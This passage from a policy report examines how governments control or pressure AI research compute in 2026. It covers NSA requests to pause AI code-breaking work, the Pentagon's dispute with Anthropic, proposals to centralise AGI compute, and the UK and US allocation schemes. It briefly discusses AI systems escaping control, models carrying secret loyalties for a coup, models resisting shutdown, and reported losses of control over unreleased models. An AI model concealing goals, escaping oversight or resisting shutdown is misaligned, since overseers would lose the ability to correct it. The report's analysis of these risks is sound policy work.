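The main difference is that NAIRR spreads control among the NSF, an outside operator and the universities and companies that supply the computers. In the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department owns the largest machines, pays for many of the projects and writes the vetting rules. A department official who wanted to stop a project would have several ways to do it without another organisation's agreement.

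The mission's yearly report must cover the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships and scientific results. Like the operator's report under the draft CREATE AI Act, it does not have to mention refused applications.

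## US government pressure on companies that own compute, 2026

Companies own most AI compute, so the US government cannot control research on it just by deciding who gets computing time, and in 2026 officials used other kinds of influence. The National Security Agency reportedly asked three AI companies to pause research on breaking codes, though no known law required them to agree. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk after a dispute over two limits on the military use of its models, and courts have disagreed about whether the label was lawful.

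### What the companies found

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described two cryptographic attacks that the company's researchers had found using an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

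HAWK is an example of post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Governments and companies are gradually replacing older codes such as RSA with post-quantum methods. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, because experts were still testing the replacements.

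The next discoveries were more serious because they concerned codes already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the codes or publish their methods.

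The private talks with the government began in the summer and also involved Google, according to VandeHei's Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). The companies had not broken the main forms of encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The NSA therefore had reason to care how three private companies used their own chips.

### The reported request to pause

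The government made the discoveries public on 2 December. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected codes. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). In that notice, it described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

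The two assessments are compatible. A weakness that nobody can yet exploit still endangers today's secrets, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, publicly supported the faster move, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Everything known about a pause comes from anonymous sources.

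Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement. They announced no pause and defended testing models for this ability before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used codes.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, cited two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused work at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. The second rule resembles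 the voluntary review that academics accepted in the early 1980s.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the government's role. On a podcast aired on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. He did not confirm that OpenAI had paused anything.

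*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology" and described its work with the companies as collaboration that would let them develop AI "at full speed". The denial does not directly address whether the agency asked for a pause in cryptography research. Officials could believe that halting one kind of research does not slow AI as a whole.

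The extent of the pause is also unclear from the anonymous accounts. VandeHei wrote that it was uncertain whether every company had agreed. On 30 November, weeks into its supposed pause, Anthropic published new AI-generated findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind many post-quantum codes. The pause may have covered only new attacks on codes in use, or it may have allowed the company to publish work it had already finished.

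### Should the research wait?

The NSA argues that foreign intelligence services are targeting the companies' "models, research, and people". VandeHei reported that officials particularly fear China could steal this work. A new mathematical attack may be short enough to describe in a brief document, so a single theft could be enough to reveal it. Replacing the vulnerable codes takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, and they have more experts than most hospitals or local governments. A delay could give hospitals and local governments time to catch up.

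Shafi Goldwasser of MIT won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, including cooperation with security agencies when people need time to fix a weakness, but opposes slower research. She argues that codes become trustworthy by surviving repeated attacks from independent experts, and she doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies.

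The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian put the second argument more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' anonymous sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind American AI. If both figures are right, the pause has lasted about two-thirds as long as the American lead. However, the 90-day figure is a rough estimate of the gap in general ability, and Chinese researchers may be further ahead or behind in code-breaking.

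The case for delay is strongest for detailed attacks on codes that people cannot replace quickly. It is much weaker for research on the post-quantum replacements. If those have a flaw, people need to know before they spend years installing them.

Governments often require security clearances for secret government work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science, according to Reuters. A clearance requirement would also be a problem for AI companies because they employ many foreign cryptographers. Officials could classify a researcher's own work in a way that barred her from reading it. The companies would have to seek exemptions or assign the most important research to Americans.

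### What legal power the NSA has

Nobody has identified a law that let the NSA order the reported pause. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

Existing powers give officials limited means to keep a company's research secret. Officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which does not normally include a company's independent discoveries. They can impose secrecy on a patent application, as they did with George Davida's encryption device in 1978, but a company can avoid this by not applying for a patent. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, enforces export controls. These can restrict sharing unpublished technology with foreign citizens, even inside the United States, but they largely exempt published research.

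The First Amendment would also limit a formal ban. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. An order against publishing a new attack would therefore face a serious challenge. It is less clear whether the Constitution protects running a model to search for such an attack.

A voluntary pause avoids these questions, because officials issue no order that a judge could review. The company's researchers cannot easily object either, because an employer is allowed to tell its staff to work on something else.

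### Unpublicised review of new models

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He nevertheless approved of it, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

This is weaker evidence than the reports of a pause in cryptography research, because it comes from one article that doesn't identify any models, companies, dates or sources. "Rejected" could mean that officials stopped a release, asked for better safeguards, or declined to use a model themselves. No known law gives the NSA a general power to block an AI model, though bills in Congress would give that power to another part of government.

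There are good reasons for a review. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test whether the most advanced models could break codes, and publishing every test could help attackers. But outside researchers cannot study a model that officials have held back, and may never learn that it exists. Officials could also cite security to delay a model whose political answers they disliked, though there is no evidence that they have done so. They could reduce suspicion by publishing how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and the general grounds for any delay.

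### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon pressured Anthropic much more openly. In July 2025 it gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

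Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected that demand in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He said officials had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to remove the limits. Amodei considered the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security.

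The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might allow sabotage or spying. The Pentagon acted under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California, who also heard *Thakur*, temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order. In August the court found this designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

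The government's concern is reasonable, because a commander who depends on an AI system needs to know that its maker will not change or disable it during an operation. But nearly every company that updates software remotely has similar power over it, so the argument could apply to many suppliers. The Pentagon could also have protected itself by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The label did more, because it could discourage other customers and deter other companies from setting their own limits.

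On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, leaving the company with a win under one law and a loss under the other.

### Whether researchers lost access to Claude

Trump's February order was the greater danger to government scientists because it covered every agency. Anthropic announced in 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was making Claude available to about 10,000 staff. It is unclear whether Livermore or other national laboratories withdrew access after the order, or restored it once Judge Lin intervened.

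University researchers were less exposed. The two procurement laws cover what the government and its contractors buy, so they do not stop a university from paying for Claude with its own money. A laboratory with a Pentagon contract might have to avoid Claude in that work. Donated access, such as the access Anthropic offered to climate researchers through NAIRR, is not an ordinary government purchase, and no NAIRR user is known to have lost it because of the dispute.

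The imagined researcher looking for hidden goals could continue her project because she runs a downloaded model on her own compute allocation. If she worked at a federal agency and wanted to compare that model with Claude, an order like Trump's could stop the comparison even if nobody objected to her research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

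In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Outside audits could help safety researchers, especially if the auditors published their findings. They could also reveal that a company had neglected security while officials relied on it to guard dangerous discoveries. Much depends on who chooses the auditors, which records they can see, and whether they pass customers' usage data to the government.

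The accord also connects company oversight with the intelligence agencies through Jay Clayton, who leads the president's Super Intelligence Task Force and, as Director of National Intelligence, oversees the NSA. A company that receives a request from the NSA may reasonably wonder whether refusing would affect its treatment under the accord. No published evidence shows that Clayton or anyone else has threatened a company in this way.

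### When a request becomes coercion

The Supreme Court considered indirect pressure of this kind in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, wanted insurers to stop working with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. According to the NRA, she privately offered to go easier on the insurance market Lloyd's for unrelated violations if it cut back its business with gun groups.

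The justices unanimously held that, if the NRA's account was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade companies to stop doing business with it, but they may not threaten companies with government action to punish or suppress the organisation's speech. A threat need not be explicit. Judges must decide whether there was one by considering together the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, how the company understood the official, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

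The four developments of 2026 look quite different under this test.

| | Published evidence of a threat | Whose speech might be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography pause | None | Researchers who want to publish attacks on codes |
| Review of unreleased models | None, though officials reportedly rejected some models | Unknown |
| Action against Anthropic | Amodei described two threats, and officials carried one out | Anthropic, which had publicly defended limits on surveillance and weapons |
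| White House accord | None | None directly, unless the standards cover what models may say |

The government's treatment of Anthropic fits the principle in *Vullo* best, although officials punished the speaker directly instead of working through another company. It also makes the other requests harder to judge, because an official making a polite request may not need to mention consequences to a company that has just watched a competitor suffer them. But this alone cannot prove coercion. Otherwise, one dispute would make every later government request unlawful. The companies may also have agreed because they thought the government was right, as Altman's remarks suggest.

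Even strong pressure over cryptography might not violate the rule in *Vullo*, because the NSA appears to be worried about a dangerous technique rather than anyone's opinions. The rule would apply much more clearly if an official told a cloud company to close the imagined researcher's account because she had criticised the government's chosen AI model. She could sue the official even though the company closed the account, just as the NRA sued Vullo over insurers' decisions.

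She would still have to prove that the official caused the closure. The 2024 lawsuit over officials' contacts with social media companies failed because the plaintiffs could not show such a link. A private phone call and a company's broad right to refuse customers would make the link even harder to prove.

Even if she won, she might not get compensation either. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, an appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Officials who make similar threats now will find it harder to use that defence, since the Supreme Court's ruling has made the law clearer.

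## Proposals to put advanced AI compute under a single authority, 2023 to 2026

The US officials who pressured AI companies in 2026 left the companies in control of their own chips. Since 2023, several researchers and one official commission have proposed giving a national project, an international laboratory or a treaty body control of the compute needed for the most advanced AI. No government has adopted such a plan, but four bills in Congress would let federal officials stop some AI development without taking control of the compute.

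### One American or allied project

Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that start-ups could not protect such a powerful technology from foreign spies and should not control it. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It wanted long government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so the plan could have funded several competing efforts instead of merging them.

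In a merged project, officials and the scientists they appointed would decide which experiments to run. Nobody outside could repeat the largest experiments, because the project would hold the chips. The Genesis Mission is also modelled on the Manhattan Project, but companies keep their own compute and research programmes.

Forethought, a group that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, describes a looser design in its research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). One project would train the models, and many companies would adapt them and compete to sell access. The companies could study how the models behave, but only the project could decide how to train them. The law could also bar the project from buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

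### An international laboratory

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, though companies could still build specialised systems. The consortium would choose what to study, and a scientist whose project it turned down would have no other laboratory to try. The proposal does not explain how governments would agree on the ban or enforce it.

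Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that people who take seriously the possibility of AGI leading to a world government should prefer a project run by a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement. Each member country would have a fixed share of the votes, and countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible promises that their sovereignty would be respected. A member with more than half the votes could set the research programme alone, so the prospects of unpopular projects would depend heavily on how the founders divided the votes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, though the group published it as unfinished work.

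### A treaty to supervise chips

Other proposals aim to stop anyone from building the most advanced AI, at least for now. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or giving an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Anyone with a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to keep it at a site that inspectors could monitor. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. International officials would therefore help decide which methods scientists could study and how many chips they could use.

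Suppose that the researcher looking for hidden goals gets 256 H100s. That is 16 times the limit for unsupervised clusters, so she would have to work at a monitored site. In six weeks her chips would perform

256 × 3.6 million seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

If she used all of this to retrain the model, she would use almost four times the limit. But she mainly wants to run and examine the model, which the training limits would not cover. She would still need officials to accept that a method for finding hidden goals was not prohibited research.

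Forethought has also published a case for much narrower restrictions. International projects would limit only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI's ability to do AI research, and would encourage useful ones such as forecasting. The article concedes that this may not be technically feasible. Under a related proposal, the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI passed agreed thresholds, and use the time to convene other countries to draft treaties.

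### The case for concentration

Companies that fear losing a race have a reason to cut short their safety tests, and a single project would remove much of that pressure. It would also mean fewer attempts to build dangerous systems. Suppose that each of five projects has a 5% chance of creating an AI system that escapes human control. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one project does so is

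1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

A single project with a 5% risk would be much safer than five projects that each carry that risk. But if secrecy or poor management raised its risk above 23%, it would be more dangerous than all five together. The five would probably use similar methods and make some of the same mistakes, which would lower their combined risk. The single project would then become more dangerous than the five at some level below 23%.

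Combining the country's chips might also give the United States a longer lead over China. Forethought points out that a longer lead could make the race less intense, because the leading country would have time to stop for safety work at the most dangerous moment. It doubts that this would happen in practice, because China might respond by merging its own projects, and American politicians who had created a project to beat China might find it hard to justify a pause.

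Security against theft is another advantage. A thief who copies a finished model gets the benefit of its training without needing the chips used to train it. One project would have fewer security systems to defend than five companies, and could use the government's best protection.

One authority could stop dangerous work quickly, because the director of a single project could halt it with one order. A regulator facing several companies has to find out what each is doing and persuade or force all of them to stop, while any company that holds out gains on the rest. This may be the most important argument for a single authority among people who expect AI to become uncontrollable soon, and it is why some of them accept restrictions on research that they would oppose in any other field.

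### Company control as the alternative

Advocates of public control also argue that a few companies already have much of the power that critics fear giving to the state. The companies decide which advanced models to build, which to release and who may examine them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about licensed private inspectors, says the best independent testing groups "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". A company can refuse a critic access without a hearing, and the First Amendment does not restrain it as it restrains officials.

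Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. Companies decide how far their voluntary promises go, including those in the White House accord.

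This is a good argument for oversight, but it does not show that one authority should own or control the compute. A researcher whom one company turns away can approach another or study a model that anyone can download, and she might lose both options under a single project. Congress could also make companies more open without merging them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a legal safe harbour for people who study companies' AI systems and rewards for those who find safety flaws.

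### The case against concentration

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, though it calls the question very uncertain. Its judgment depends partly on the alternative to a single project. Governments could regulate several companies to reduce reckless racing, and competition sometimes helps safety because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

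A merged project would lose outside scrutiny, because few people elsewhere would have the skill, equipment and motive to show that its tests were flawed. Its own staff might notice a mistake, but a secret project could forbid them from discussing it with outsiders. The project could also keep its best systems for itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them.

The security argument is also weaker than it first appears. A single project holding everything valuable would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it had more staff and buildings than the separate companies, spies would also have more ways in. The government could instead require every company to meet the same high security standard, though Forethought does not claim to know which arrangement would lose fewer secrets.

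Designers could build checks and balances into a single project, but Forethought thinks they would be easier to undo than competition. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals. If a single project stopped sharing its models or publishing its risk assessments, it would only be breaking a rule, which its leaders might by then be powerful enough to change.

### Which steps toward a coup depend on compute

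The most serious danger is that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make this easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Developers could secretly train AI systems to keep serving one person after other organisations adopt them. A small group could keep the best AI tools for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself.

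Replacing soldiers and officials with AI does not require pooled compute. A president could buy obedient systems from a private supplier and install them across the armed forces while several other companies kept their own data centres. The best protection would be rules on what military AI may do and whose orders it may follow.

Pooling compute would make secret loyalties harder to discover, because fewer outside experts would have comparable models. But testing a finished model usually takes far less compute than training it, so a single project could reduce this danger by giving independent testers its models and a modest number of chips. The imagined researcher's method for finding hidden goals would be useful for this testing, which is one reason a group planning a coup would want to stop her.

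Exclusive access to the best AI model depends heavily on compute, because training the model takes many chips and having more chips lets a group run more copies at once. If one authority held nearly all the chips, nobody else could catch up. Spreading them among companies would not remove the danger, because one company could still use an unreleased model in secret. However, its lead might last only months.

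Who can authorise the use of AI chips matters more than where the chips are. If one official controls fifty data centres, control is as concentrated as it would be with a single building. A single building could be safer if several governments had to approve each large training run, though the chip-based locks that might enforce this do not yet exist.

### Classifying AI research

A government could also control advanced AI by making some of the research secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a system modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. The system would let federal agencies classify AI methods developed without government money, which they generally cannot do today.

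Mark and Scher use the early history of atomic research to support the idea. In 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists chose not to publish several findings, the most important of which was that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Secrecy kept the correct result from an enemy. But the German error also lasted because nobody who knew better could point it out, and a faulty safety test in a secret AI project could go uncorrected for the same reason.

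Classifying AI research would face a large constitutional obstacle. Mark and Scher think it would be a prior restraint on speech, and that the government would have to prove a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They expect courts to be more tolerant of licences for releasing AI models, because the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They consider both policies sound but do not argue that governments should prioritize them.

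The government has made one well-known attempt to use the Atomic Energy Act against a publisher. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the law. AI methods would be harder to contain than bomb designs because thousands of people already work with them.

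Safety research could continue under classification, but mostly among people with security clearances. An agency could try to classify methods that make AI more capable and leave safety tests open, but as Gan noted, the same work often improves capabilities and tests safety. If the imagined researcher found out how a model conceals its goals, officials might decide the finding would help someone build a more deceptive model. Her result could become secret the day she obtained it, and she might be unable to show it to her students or describe it in her next application for computing time.

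Under a treaty that banned building larger models, scientists could still study existing ones but could not test whether safety techniques work at a larger scale. Supporters can reasonably answer that nobody needs protection from a model that does not exist, but the missing evidence would matter later, when governments had to decide whether to lift the ban.

### Four bills in Congress

Officials may already be using part of this power without a new law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that one of the new bills would in effect make the administration's current approach official. Both accounts fit the Axios report of secret reviews, but neither names a blocked model, and both may rely on the same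 reporting.

None of the four bills was law in early December 2026.

| Bill | What it would forbid | Who would decide | Position of outside research |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, once officials order a halt | The Commerce Secretary | The July version covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model without approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on independent inspectors | Approval applies to release |
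| SAFE AI Act | Releasing models that officials find unacceptably dangerous; exceeding any limits on how fast capabilities grow | The Commerce Secretary and government evaluators inside companies | Aimed at frontier AI companies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or deploying superintelligence; all advanced AI development until a regulator is ready | A new cabinet-level agency | The sponsors' summary lists no exemption |

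The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), has the most detailed limits on officials. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding of danger. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. That rule could lead officials to issue written orders, which judges can review, instead of pressuring companies informally, though an agency might still ask a company to agree voluntarily.

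The July version defines a catastrophe partly as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would do little about officials who used a model to gather power for themselves while staying within the law. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

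Its compute threshold would exempt most academics, and the July version let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. However, the compute counted includes a model's original training as well as any "substantial modification", so a university that retrained a downloaded frontier model might itself become a frontier developer, depending on how officials defined "substantial". If the imagined researcher only ran the model, she would probably stay outside the law.

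Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under its licensing system, the government would make its decision before a model's release instead of waiting for an emergency. As with the reported secret reviews, officials could use delays for political ends, so the criteria and deadlines would matter a great deal.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling compute. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they use to develop them. Compute is one of the main resources, so officials could probably cap it. They could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of these powers would not take effect for 18 months, though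 the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process". Jacobs argued that no industry should police itself. It is unclear whether either the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act specifically exempts academic research.

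Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Sanders's office argued that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to honour the promise. The bill would make those promises legally binding.

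*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence very broadly. The definition covers any AI system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Officials could argue that some existing models already qualify. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious university might stop its staff from working with any model that comes close to meeting the definition.

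The pause on advanced development would last until the new agency had written its rules, and the summary gives no deadline. The agency would also supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. That could protect the public, but safety researchers sometimes need to study a model with such an ability so they can learn how to detect it in others. Without an exemption, the imagined researcher could lose the model she was testing if she found a dangerous ability in it.

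## Safeguards against political misuse of research compute

Most of the protections researchers need already exist somewhere, though often in programmes not designed to prevent political misuse. Rules on who gets computing time are the best developed. Rules on who may see usage data are weaker, and very little protects research when officials informally ask a company to stop it.

### Open eligibility and expert review in ACCESS

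ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on shared computers, accepts projects from any field and with any source of funding. Researchers without a grant can apply, but each is limited to one project, and reviewers must also judge its scientific merit. Officials therefore cannot disadvantage a subject just by leaving it off a priority list, as they can with NAIRR.

Reviewers use four published criteria: whether the methods suit the question, whether the planned experiments are necessary and sufficient, whether the project would use the machine efficiently, and whether it matches any supporting grant. None of the criteria concerns the government's policies.

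Small requests need an abstract or a one-page description and usually get an answer within two weeks. The imagined researcher's 258,000 GPU-hours would probably put her in the largest category. A committee of volunteer experts considers requests in that category twice a year. Members cannot discuss proposals from their own institutions or recent collaborators, and applicants receive written reviews.

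The committee makes its recommendations without considering how much computing time is available. If it recommends more than the machines can provide, a formula cuts large requests more than small ones. Using a formula makes it harder for an official to shrink one unwelcome project. But the formula also favours projects with NSF grants, so a researcher whose grant the NSF cancelled in 2025 could also lose priority for computing time.

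The appeals process is weaker. Researchers have four weeks to contest a reduced allocation, but they cannot appeal an outright rejection and must submit a revised request in the next round. If possible, the original reviewers consider the appeal. They may correct a misunderstanding, but they are unlikely to correct their own bias. A stronger system would send rejections to different experts and let them compare the scores of similar projects.

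Even after an application succeeds, the organisations that run the machines can decline the researcher's request to use a particular machine. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), they can also suspend or end her access, and the policy does not guarantee her a hearing.

The NSF approves ACCESS's rules and can narrow them. After an NSF notice in July 2025, ACCESS stopped accepting people without an institution, including retired and self-employed scientists. It also began closing the accounts of users associated with organisations on US security lists. This rule has real security reasons, and the lists are public, so most people can check whether it affects them. But the change shows that the NSF can quickly exclude whole groups without a vote in Congress. A law could make protections more durable, though the draft CREATE AI Act doesn't ban political criteria or create a right of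 appeal.

### Britain's Haldane principle and its AI Research Resource

British governments have long accepted that ministers may set broad research priorities but should leave the choice of projects to experts. This idea is called the Haldane principle, after Richard Haldane, a politician who led a 1918 review of government. The UK Parliament's *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines it as the view that decisions on individual proposals are best made after assessing their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review. Ministers must consider the principle when they fund or direct the research councils through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder.

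The British Academy (2017) expected this to ensure that people with the right expertise would decide on individual proposals. The legal definition is weaker because it calls for an evaluation before the decision but does not say who should decide.

This gap matters for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's main programme of public compute for AI. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours per project, but the project had to fit priorities such as medical research, fusion energy and quantum technology. The imagined researcher could have requested enough time, but only by presenting her work as "AI for scientific discovery", a category whose description includes new algorithms and does not mention safety.

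Each applicant reviewed up to five of the other applicants' proposals. The organisers divided applicants into pools so that nobody could improve their own chances by giving a rival a low score. They then sorted the proposals into three tiers. If the top tier contained too many proposals, a partial lottery would decide among them, and those in the middle tier could enter a lottery for any remaining time. Lotteries are a useful safeguard because they prevent officials from choosing a political ally over an equally good applicant.

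But a team from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade makes the final decision. The ministry also takes part in the assessment and receives the applications, including personal information. The organisers reserve the right to change the process. Experts review the proposals first, so the arrangement is consistent with the wording of the Haldane principle, but it gives the ministry a larger role than the British Academy seems to have expected.

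It is also unclear whether the legal duty covers AIRR. The UK Parliament applied the duty to grants and directions that concern the research councils' functions, but the AIRR call awards computing time and no money. There is no known case of the ministry rejecting an AIRR project for political reasons.

Some of AIRR's capacity does not go through open competition. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) describes its approach to allocation as "Inclusivity, but not equality" and guarantees time for two government bodies: the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI development. Each decides how to use its share. The government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), an early call in support of the unit's mission, included defence and national security among its four priorities.

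The AI Security Institute's share of AIRR lets it test a dangerous model without waiting for a competition. But the institute is part of the government, so its share cannot replace independent research on a government chatbot. Officials can pause anyone's access to AIRR for urgent national needs. They promise to give as much notice as possible but do not define "urgent".

AIRR has a more open route for small projects. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months for AI-related research. With that, the imagined researcher could run her 256 GPUs for 39 hours, which would let her test her method but not finish the experiment.

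### The European Union's supercomputer rules

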